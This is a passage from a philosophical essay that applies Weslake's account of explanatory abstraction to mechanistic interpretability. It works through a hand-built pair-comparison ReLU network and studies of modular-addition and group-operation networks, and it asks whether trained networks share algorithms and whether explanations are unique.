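A person can follow two explanations of a small neural network's output from start to finish, just as a physicist can follow both derivations of Kepler's law of areas. One explanation goes through the network's exact arithmetic, and the other describes the procedure that the arithmetic carries out. Weslake doesn't discuss neural networks, so this comparison extends his account.

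A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and usually applies one more simple operation. Engineers rarely choose the weights. A training procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are good enough. People can therefore build a network that works well without knowing how it works.

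A weight-level explanation of an output cites the exact weights and the arithmetic the network performs on the input. An algorithm-level explanation cites the procedure the network follows, regardless of which weights implement it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of networks, mostly want algorithm-level explanations.

Researchers already have the explanation of a neural network by its weights, although for a large network it is far too long for anyone to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly and can alter any part of a network at will, yet still don't understand how it solves its task. Physicists have never had this much knowledge of a gas or control over it, so they have had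 to imagine its lower-level explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "straightforward explanation" for the full record of a network's arithmetic on one input. This record is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output. They say it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Weslake can't give that reason, since he doesn't count simplicity as an explanatory virtue. He would have to object that the record applies to too few possible systems.

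Using the record alone would also make the comparison unfair, as would using a bare list of which molecule hit which. The weight-level explanation should also include the general rules for calculating outputs from weights and inputs. It then implies what the network would do with any other input, or if any weight were different.

### Marr's three levels

Discussions of this choice usually start from a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information:

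- **Computational:** what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
- **Algorithmic:** how the system represents its input and output, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
- **Implementation:** how the procedure is physically realized.

The first two levels are easy to confuse. Suppose a system receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and must decide whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation. The answer is yes for (1,0,0,1), because both pairs are unequal, and no for (1,1,0,1), because only the first pair is equal. One procedure checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. Another adds all four numbers and checks whether the total is even. The two procedures always give the same answer for 0s and 1s, so they are the same at the computational level, but they are different algorithms. If we also allow 2s, they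 give different answers for (0,2,1,1), because only the second pair is equal but the total is even.

It is less clear where weights belong in Marr's scheme. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place both the weights and the hardware at the implementation level. But weights aren't physical in the way transistors are, since a network with the same weights can run on many kinds of chip, or be worked out on paper. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, call a network a "virtual substrate". They add that one can describe the implementation itself more or less abstractly, for instance in terms of single neurons or larger modules. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, also treats the implementation level as too coarse and divides it into three.

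A weight-level explanation leaves out nearly all the physics of the machine. In Weslake's terms, it is more abstract than a full physical account of the chip. Comparing it with an algorithm-level explanation doesn't test fundamentalism, because both are higher-level explanations, like the genetic and phenotypic explanations that Potochnik compares. Weslake's conditions may fail to rank the weight-level and algorithm-level explanations.

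### What it takes to implement an algorithm

To apply the conditions, we need to know which systems carry out a given algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a definition that suits Weslake's purposes, because they also hold that to explain something is to answer w-questions about it. They treat the network and the algorithm as two sets of variables, each variable calculated from others, so that one can intervene on either. The network implements the algorithm if we can match the two in the following way:

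1. Each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units in the network. Some units may be left over.
2. A rule translates the values of each group of units into a value of the matching variable. It may leave some values untranslated.
3. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we get what we would have got by making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that.

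If L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm and τ the translation of values, the third condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a match.

To meet this condition, the network must produce correct outputs, and its parts must depend on one another in the same way as the steps of the algorithm.

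Geiger and colleagues let us redescribe the units in new coordinates before we match them. Trained networks often need this step, including the networks that learned to compare pairs in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). If any redescription is allowed, the definition becomes very permissive. The example below has hand-chosen weights and needs no redescription, so it avoids this problem.

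### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues describe a network for the task of comparing relations, a simplified version of one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It has four inputs, two layers of four units and a single output, with 36 weights in all. Its units use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The first layer calculates

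h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum is the gap between the first two numbers, a = |x₁ − x₂|. Similarly, h₃ + h₄ is the gap b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer calculates ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit gives these four numbers the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

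An output of zero means "same relation", and anything above zero means "different relation". When the inputs are 0s and 1s, there are only four cases:

| Gap a | Gap b | Before the last ReLU | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |

These answers are correct. To show that the network also implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results, we match "the first pair is equal" with the units h₁ and h₂, and "the second pair is equal" with h₃ and h₄. A pair counts as equal when its two units have the same value.

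We can test the match by intervening. On input (1,1,1,0) the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the output is 0.01. Now we set h₁ and h₂ to 1 and 0, the values they would have had if the first pair had been (1,0). Both gaps are then 1, and the output falls to zero. If we change only the algorithm's first result, from "equal" to "unequal", its answer likewise changes to "same". The output depends only on the two gaps, so the four rows of the table cover every intervention of this sort.

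Some other interventions break the match. If we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, the translation rule counts the first pair as equal, because the two units have the same value, but the network behaves as if the pair differed by 2. If the second pair is equal, the algorithm's answer is "same", while the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different". No input can produce this state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. *Causal Abstraction* therefore limits the interventions to values that some permitted input produces. This limit is reasonable, but it means that whether the network implements the algorithm depends on which inputs are permitted, and that matters for Weslake's conditions.

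### Weslake's conditions with inputs of 0 and 1

If the two weights of −0.99 are changed to −0.9, and the inputs are still 0s and 1s, the network's output is zero in the same cases as before and 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the others. The new network therefore implements the same algorithm. So does a network with any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 in place of 0.99.

Suppose we want to explain why the 0.99 network's output is zero for the input (1,0,0,1). In the weight-level explanation, the particular component is the input and the 36 weights, and the general component is the rules of the arithmetic. In the algorithm-level explanation, the particular component is that both pairs are unequal. The general component is that the system checks whether each pair is equal and gives zero when the two results match. (One could move the weights into the general component. This would not affect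 abstraction, which depends on both components together.)

For Weslake, the algorithm-level explanation is more abstract than the weight-level one if it applies to every possible system the weight-level one applies to, and to some others. It meets the first condition because any system that performs this arithmetic with these weights implements the algorithm on 0s and 1s. We can prove this, so we don't need a contested assumption about supervenience like the one we needed when explaining a wince by pain. It meets the second condition because it also applies to the 0.9 network, which the weight-level explanation does not cover.

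It isn't more informative, however. The weight-level explanation implies that the 0.9 network would give the same answers, because its rules cover other weights too. It also shows which changes to the weights are harmless. If an engineer saved memory by rounding every weight to one decimal place, 0.99 would become 1, and the output would be

ReLU(|a − b| − (a + b)) = 0

for every input, so the network would never report a difference. Replacing 0.99 by 0.9 is a much larger change and does no harm. Someone who knew only the algorithm could not have predicted either result. This is the same trade-off as with the gas.

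By the same reasoning, an explanation at Marr's computational level is more abstract still. The explanation "Both pairs are unequal, and the system's output is zero whenever the pairs show the same relation" also applies to a program that adds the four numbers and checks whether the total is even. But we can't use it to work out what would happen if we altered h₁ and h₂. So abstraction alone gives no reason to stop at the algorithm. The reason must be that a more abstract explanation leaves too many questions about the network's parts unanswered.

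### Larger inputs

The units can receive any numbers, not just 0 and 1. The input (20,0,1,0) has gaps of 20 and 1, so both pairs are unequal and the output should be zero. But the 0.9 network gives

19 − 0.9 × 21 = 0.1

which wrongly means "different". The 0.99 network gets this case right, since 19 − 0.99 × 21 is negative. On (200,0,1,0), however, it gives

199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01

and is also wrong.

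The algorithm can't explain these errors, because a system that really checked each pair for equality wouldn't make them. The weights do explain them. If c is the weight in question, so that c is 0.9 or 0.99, and both pairs are unequal, the output is wrongly above zero whenever

larger gap / smaller gap > (1 + c) / (1 − c)

The right-hand side is 19 when c is 0.9 and 199 when c is 0.99. The following table gives the share of all possible inputs on which each network is wrong, when every input is a whole number in the given range:

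| Inputs from 0 to | 0.9 network | 0.99 network |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | none | none |
| 20 | 0.08% | none |
| 200 | about 6% | about one in a million |

No choice of weights would remove the errors for all numbers, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its inputs. For (0,0,1,0) the output has to be above zero, because only the first pair is equal. If we raise the first input by a small enough amount, the output will still be above zero, but it should be zero because both pairs are now unequal.

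So Weslake's first condition holds only for a limited range of inputs. Suppose a system must get every whole number from 0 to 200 right to count as implementing the algorithm. The weight-level explanation then covers the 0.99 network, but the algorithm-level one does not. The algorithm-level explanation does cover an ordinary program that tests numbers for equality, which the weight-level one misses because the program has no weights. Since each explanation covers a system that the other doesn't, neither is more abstract. The algorithm-level explanation stops covering the 0.99 network once whole numbers above 199 are allowed, and the 0.9 network once whole numbers above 19 are allowed.

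Strictly, the algorithm-level explanation then no longer explains the network's output, because it describes a procedure that the network doesn't follow. As with the gas law, Weslake has to allow an explanation to apply approximately. If we tolerate one error in a million, the algorithm-level explanation applies to the 0.99 network again and is again the more abstract of the two. It's harder to say whether 6% is tolerable. *Causal Abstraction* describes a way to measure the mismatch, as the proportion of interventions on which a network and an algorithm give different outputs, but we would still have to decide how much mismatch to accept.

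One can also look for an algorithm that makes the same errors as the network, instead of tolerating them. The 0.9 network's output is above zero exactly when one gap is more than 19 times the other. This ratio test is also a procedure, and the network follows it for all inputs, including those it gets wrong. The test is more abstract than the list of weights, since doubling all four weights of the output unit would leave it unchanged. It is less abstract than the equality check when the inputs are 0s and 1s, because it covers the 0.9 network but not the 0.99 network. So there can be several algorithm-level explanations, and in this case the ones that fit more networks hold for fewer inputs.

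Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice. If a network almost follows a simple algorithm, by their definition it strictly implements only the more complicated one that reproduces its mistakes. They suggest two reasons why the simple algorithm might still explain more. The larger system might treat the mistakes as errors and tend to correct them, or simple algorithms might generally be better guides to what a network will do next. Neither reason applies to the 0.9 network, because nothing corrects its mistakes and the simple algorithm gives the wrong prediction for (20,0,1,0).

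*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) suggests a better way to keep the simple description. It argues that a system of explicit rules can correctly describe the problem people are solving, even if a mechanism more like a neural network only approximates those rules. The equality check would then approximately describe what the network computes, and the ratio test would describe how the network computes it. That would move the equality check from Marr's algorithmic level to his computational level.

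### Which possible systems to count

The claim that an algorithm-level explanation fits more possible systems could refer to three kinds of system. The narrowest kind is a network with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers and units, but different weights, such as one retrained from different random starting weights. We might also count networks with different architectures. Most broadly, we might count systems made of something else. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the examples of Python code on one computer, C++ on another and a person sorting index cards by hand.

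Weslake counts every logically possible system, so all three kinds are relevant to abstraction, and the 0.9 network counts even if no training run would ever produce it. Whether networks trained from different seeds learn the same algorithm is a separate, empirical question. If they do, one explanation can usefully cover many real networks, but by Weslake's definition it would be just as abstract if they didn't.

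A list of every setting of the weights that implements the algorithm would still cover fewer systems than the algorithm does, because it leaves out the Python program and the person with the cards, which have no weights. This helps Weslake with the problem of disjunctions. If only networks with this layout counted, the list would cover everything the algorithm does, and he would have to concede that the two explanations were equivalent. In the case of the gas, he had to appeal to gases that obey a false theory of mechanics, but here he can appeal to systems that could actually be built, such as a laptop running the program.

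Clarke's method could produce a longer list of physical states that included the laptop and the person. But that list would no longer be a list of weights, so it would not show that a weight-level explanation can be equally abstract.

Psychologists have also used the same task to test abstract thought, and Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons have not been shown to. If a child and a network both checked each pair and compared the results, one algorithm-level explanation would cover both. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, consider deep networks the most plausible examples so far of man-made systems that realize sophisticated cognitive functions. But they deny that this makes it possible to study the mind without studying the brain or its artificial analogues. Weslake can agree, because a more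 abstract explanation doesn't specify which systems it applies to, and we have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it applies there.

A sceptic can still ask why an explanation of this network's output should be better for also fitting a person with index cards. The fundamentalist made the same objection about the impossible gases, and using real systems instead doesn't answer it. The other weight settings give Weslake a better reply, because engineers often change a network's weights after building it, either by training it further on new material or by rounding the weights to save memory. The 0.9 network and the 0.99 network can therefore be the same network at different times. An explanation that still holds after the change is about the same system, and people who rely on the network have a reason to want one. This makes the advantage of abstraction look less like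 mere convenience in other cases, but it also brings that advantage closer to invariance, which Weslake wants to keep separate.

### What we want to explain

The weight-level explanation is better for some explananda and the algorithm-level explanation for others:

| Explanandum | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|
| The 0.99 network's output for (1,0,0,1) is zero | either |
| The 0.9 and 0.99 networks agree about every input of 0s and 1s | the algorithm |
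| The 0.99 network's output for (1,0,0,0) is 0.01 and not 0.1 | the weights |
| The 0.9 network is wrong about (20,0,1,0) and the 0.99 network is right | the weights, or two ratio tests |

The second row is like Batterman's question about why ribbons of steel buckle. We could explain the agreement by going through each network's arithmetic separately, but the algorithm-level explanation shows what the networks have in common. The third row illustrates Woodward's point that conditional irrelevance varies with the explanandum. Once we know that a network implements the algorithm, its exact weights make no further difference to whether the output is zero, but they still affect the output's size.

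Even the weights are too abstract to explain some behavior. Two common 16-bit number formats store 0.99 as about 0.9902 and about 0.9883. If the rest of the arithmetic is exact, a machine using the first format gives the right answer for (199,0,1,0), and a machine using the second does not. Someone who knew only that the weight was supposed to be 0.99 couldn't explain why the two machines give different answers.

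*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that mechanisms in biology and neuroscience rarely have a single correct level of analysis, and that different models suit different aims. It applies this lesson to neural networks, which researchers often write about as if they had one true decomposition into parts. Weslake's account is compatible with this, since he claims only that abstraction is the salient kind of depth in some contexts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the right level of precision depends on what people want to do with an explanation. Someone who needs a guarantee about a critical system needs more detail than someone who wants to monitor or steer it roughly.

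People often want an explanation that helps them predict what a system will do with new inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, we should expect the child to do as well with arrows that point up or down. The algorithm-level explanation supports this prediction because it isn't specific to faces.

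The two small networks show how such a prediction can go wrong. Anyone who tested them only on 0s and 1s would find that both implement the equality check perfectly under every permitted intervention, and would have no reason to expect trouble at 20 in one network and at 200 in the other. People would naturally extend the algorithm-level explanation to new inputs, but they can tell how far it extends only by looking at the weights.

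## Whether different trained networks share one algorithm

The 0.9 and 0.99 networks share an algorithm because someone chose their weights so that they would. Researchers have to find out whether trained networks share one. For Weslake, the answer doesn't affect how abstract an explanation is, but it determines whether an explanation of one trained network is at all informative about the next.

### Adding on a clock

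The networks that researchers understand best do modular addition: they add two numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks add hours with a modulus of 12. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The network scores every possible answer, and its output is the one with the highest score.

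One way to do this uses trigonometry. Place the numbers round a circle, 30 degrees apart, and describe each by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, which gives (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, which gives (−1, 0). Two standard formulas then add the angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

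These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle of 2. Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

That margin is small, but a second circle can widen it. If consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart on it, 2 still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the number 2 a total of 2, and no other number gets more than 1. The numbers go round the first circle once and the second circle five times, so the circles have frequencies of 1 and 5.

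Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a network trained to add modulo 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type used for language models, with over 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. A transformer's attention step can multiply information from one input by information from another, as the two formulas require.

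The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in detail used five main frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the weighted sum reduced the error on new addition problems. Removing the five frequencies cut the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues analysed only this network in detail, but they report broadly consistent results for other depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

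### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method Clock and described a second method, Pizza. They began with two one-layer transformers, both using a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention, so it had no easy way to multiply its inputs.

Pizza starts from the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 8 + 6 makes 2, and the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The sum 1 + 1 also makes 2, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. A Pizza network therefore needs several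 circles, so that pairs that fail on one circle can be solved using another.

If this is right, the score a Pizza network gives the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are, while a Clock network's score should not. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower numbers mean more dependence. The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention got 0.85. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

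They then trained many transformers with attention of intermediate strength. Weaker attention tended to produce Pizza and stronger attention Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. But only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged numbers neatly in circles, as did about 10% of the deeper ones. So even on this simple task, a new network may not use the method found in the last one.

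### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked the same question about a larger family of tasks. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives the same result as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example. Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using two types of network, seven groups and four random seeds for each combination.

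They proposed a method that generalizes Clock. The network represents each reordering by a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices to find the result. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. They tested this by removing the components that the method requires, and then removing everything else instead. For one type of network trained on the 120 reorderings, the average error score was nearly 12 without the required components and below 0.000001 with only those components.

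However, a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and the networks differed in which they used. Across 50 more seeds on the 120 reorderings, most networks used two sets, but some used more. Which sets they used varied even though the data and architecture were identical. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks share a family of mechanisms (weak universality) but not the same particular mechanisms (strong universality).

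Researchers soon disagreed even about the family of algorithms. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied reorderings of five and six objects and described a different algorithm, based on dividing the group into subsets called cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts into a more detailed one. They tested it unusually strictly, by using it to prove, without trying every input, that a network gets at least a certain share of answers right.

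A proof based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks trained on the 120 reorderings. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of these did depart from the account. A proof built in the same way from Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network. However, all 100 networks contained the basic patterns that the two earlier teams had noticed in individual units.

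The looser descriptions fit every network, but the one precise enough to support a guarantee fits about half, which is a small example of Weslake's trade-off. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

### A more general algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one large remainder problem with several smaller ones. For example, to find 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, we can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, since 12 = 3 × 4. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or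 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up this way, but McCracken and colleagues think networks do something similar. Each unit works on one circle and responds to a set of answers that are close together on it. Numbers that are close together on one circle are often far apart on another, so combining several circles singles out the right answer. This works whether the network multiplies or takes midpoints.

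To test this, they replaced the input to every unit with sine waves fitted to it, and checked whether the network still got every sum right. They did this for transformers of both kinds and for simpler networks without attention, with up to four layers. They trained ten networks at each of many training settings, and one failure counted against the setting. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large part of the range. In a separate experiment, they trained 6,000 one-layer networks, 500 for each combination of three architectures and four widths. A single wave fitted most units well, and the fit improved as the networks got wider. The later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

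The general algorithm led to a prediction that the disjunction "Clock or Pizza" does not make, which is that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This is a reason to think that the algorithm is not just the disjunction under a new name, and so not another trivial way to gain range. By a rough calculation, choosing about ln n frequencies at random, where n is the modulus, gives an even chance of a comfortable margin for the right answer. For a modulus of 113 this is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli of up to 4,999 and found that logarithmic curves fitted the numbers of frequencies very well.

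One-layer networks that receive each number as a bare label, with no learned representation, are an exception to the prediction. They use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a learned representation reduces the number of frequencies so much. They also conjecture that a version of their algorithm covers every group, but for reorderings they rely on Stander and colleagues' account, from which Wu and colleagues could not derive any guarantee.

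The general algorithm is abstract enough that McCracken and colleagues place it at Marr's computational level. That level seems too high, since the algorithm also describes how the network computes the sums, by combining circles and waves.

Other work suggests the range extends further. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time. The weights also form waves in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), which uses an unusual training procedure. The waves don't have to be smooth, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider.

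Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that networks supposed to use Clock hardly differ from Pizza networks. They trained 703 networks of each of four kinds according to their appendix, or 703 in total according to the main text. For each unit, they recorded which pair of inputs activated it most. In transformers with either kind of attention, this was usually a pair of nearly equal numbers. On a measure that is zero for identical patterns, the two kinds of transformer differed by only about 0.02, while a simpler network that adds its inputs differed from them by 0.10 and 0.12. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had analysed, the first-layer inputs also formed the same disc shape.

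This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer start out the same way. The final scores that Zhong and colleagues measured still differ, at 0.17 against 0.85, so Clock and Pizza may be better understood as ends of a range than as separate algorithms. The fourth kind of network, which receives the two inputs side by side, arranges them in a doughnut shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened doughnut and count both as one family, which is another step up in generality.

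### From exact weights to the general algorithm

These explanations form a ladder. Suppose we start with the weights of Nanda and colleagues' network and want to explain one of its answers:

| Explanation | Range gained | Prediction lost |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | (starting point) | (none) |
| Clock with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Networks with these frequencies but different weights | The exact scores, and the effect of a small change to one weight |
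| Clock with any frequencies | Networks with other frequencies or another modulus | Which wrong answers come closest to winning |
| The general algorithm | Pizza networks, and networks without attention | Whether the score drops for inputs that are far apart |

An example shows the loss on the third row. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the next-highest scores, about 2.6, go to the numbers 16 above and 16 below it. On the clock face with frequencies 1 and 5, the next-highest scores go to the numbers two above and two below. Someone who knows only that a network uses Clock can't tell which mistakes it is most likely to make if noise disturbs it.

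Every step also depends on approximation. The formula with five frequencies leaves out 5% of the variation in the scores, so the second explanation covers the original network only if we tolerate that much error.

Neither the general algorithm nor a weight-level explanation implies which weights training will produce, so neither is enough to predict the number of frequencies. The algorithm shows that a few frequencies are enough, and the experiments show that training usually finds such a solution. Explaining why requires an account of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers one, in which the wave patterns emerge from the random starting weights by a "lottery ticket" mechanism.

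### Language models

Researchers have not worked out a whole language model in this way. They compare features (patterns of activity that represent something) and circuits (small sets of connected parts that do a particular job).

The best evidence that different trained networks share an algorithm comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compares networks trained from different seeds, from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70m, a small language model. Networks trained from two seeds learn the same features but represent them by different directions in activation space, and a suitable rotation of the space makes the directions match. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so this is a much stricter standard than allowing any redescription that makes two networks agree. The paper also predicts that activation statistics will look alike across seeds after the rotation,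 while weight statistics will not. Its results at both scales are consistent with this prediction, which favours explanations above the level of weights.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four models trained from different seeds had strikingly similar large-scale structure. One prominent structure appeared in all four, but in two of the models it skipped a stage of development that it went through in the others.

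The evidence about models of different sizes is less direct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and searches each one for circuits under five input conditions. Between 57% and 82% of the connections common to all five conditions appeared in all three repetitions of the search, compared with about 1% of those found in only one condition. Each model therefore has a stable core, but that core may differ from model to model.

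The strongest evidence against a shared algorithm is that a circuit may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same task in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this in three models. Circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For this task, all three models had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked for the other. An explanation based on one of these circuits would have a narrower range than the task's name suggests, even within a single model.

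These results don't conflict, because they concern different levels. Two models can have matching features and still combine them differently. *What, Where, and How* (2026) makes a similar point about models that write code. It argues against treating universality as a yes-or-no question, and finds that the ranking of how much circuitry a model shares across languages is consistent from model to model, but the amount varies.

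The practical risk is that people will assume a circuit found in one network applies more widely than it does. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers who find a circuit in it may be tempted to treat the circuit as an account of the disease, even though another model trained on the same data from a different seed might not have that circuit.

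## Whether one network fits many algorithms

An algorithm-level explanation has a wider range when more possible systems count as carrying out the algorithm. A wide range is informative only if a system can easily fail to count. If researchers could read almost any algorithm into almost any network, every algorithm-level explanation would have a wide range, and we would learn nothing from that range.

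### Tea and traffic lights

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive view of computation, every physical system carries out every computation. The naive view requires only that we can translate the system's states into the program's states in the right order. Suppose a traffic light's program goes from red to green to amber and back to red, while a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 70, 60 and then 50. If we translate 80 and 50 as red, 70 as green and 60 as amber, then on the naive view the tea has run the traffic light's program.

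Geiger and colleagues build on an answer by David Chalmers, who required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the system, and these parts to affect one another as the program's parts do. The translation must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If a pedestrian's button would have turned the light from green straight to red, some part of the tea must play the role of the button, and changing that part must take the tea from 70 degrees straight to 80 or 50, but a cup of tea has no such part.

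Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation, which requires a match under interventions, includes both requirements. Two studies from 2025 suggest that Putnam's and Searle's argument still applies to it in part.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could search the possible explanations systematically. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three units and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

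They explained this network in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR after the rest of the network is deleted, and worked out which logic gate each unit in the circuit could be computing. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for units that respond to interventions the way the algorithm's steps do. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

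These numbers overstate how many rival explanations there are. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In one, the output is the opposite of an earlier unit, U. In another, the output is 1 only when U is 0 and a second unit, V, is 1. These disagree only when U and V are both 0, which no input causes but an intervention could, so Geiger and colleagues' definition would allow at most one of them. The 159 matches involve only two algorithms, so nearly all the differences between them are about where in the network the steps take place. That doesn't affect an explanation's range, which depends only on whether the network carries out the algorithm at all.

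The relevant number for Weslake is how many different algorithms fit one network. Méloux and colleagues tested the second network against 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly. Two of these are almost the same. One combines "not both inputs are 1" with "at least one input is 1", and the other uses the opposites. So the network fits more than one algorithm, but most of the candidates fail.

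Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. In a much larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

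Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring simpler ones would not solve the problem. They leave open whether it needs solving. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network may be content with several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but posit different entities. Weslake can accept several explanations too, since his account doesn't require each system to have only one correct explanation. Non-uniqueness would be a serious problem for him only if nearly every algorithm fitted nearly every network.

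### A mapping that contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something close to this. Their theorem concerns the step of redescribing a layer's activity in new coordinates, which trained networks often need before we can match them with an algorithm. If we allow every one-to-one redescription, any network implements any algorithm, provided that:

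- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit in the algorithm's steps, with some to spare.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs are the same as the algorithm's.

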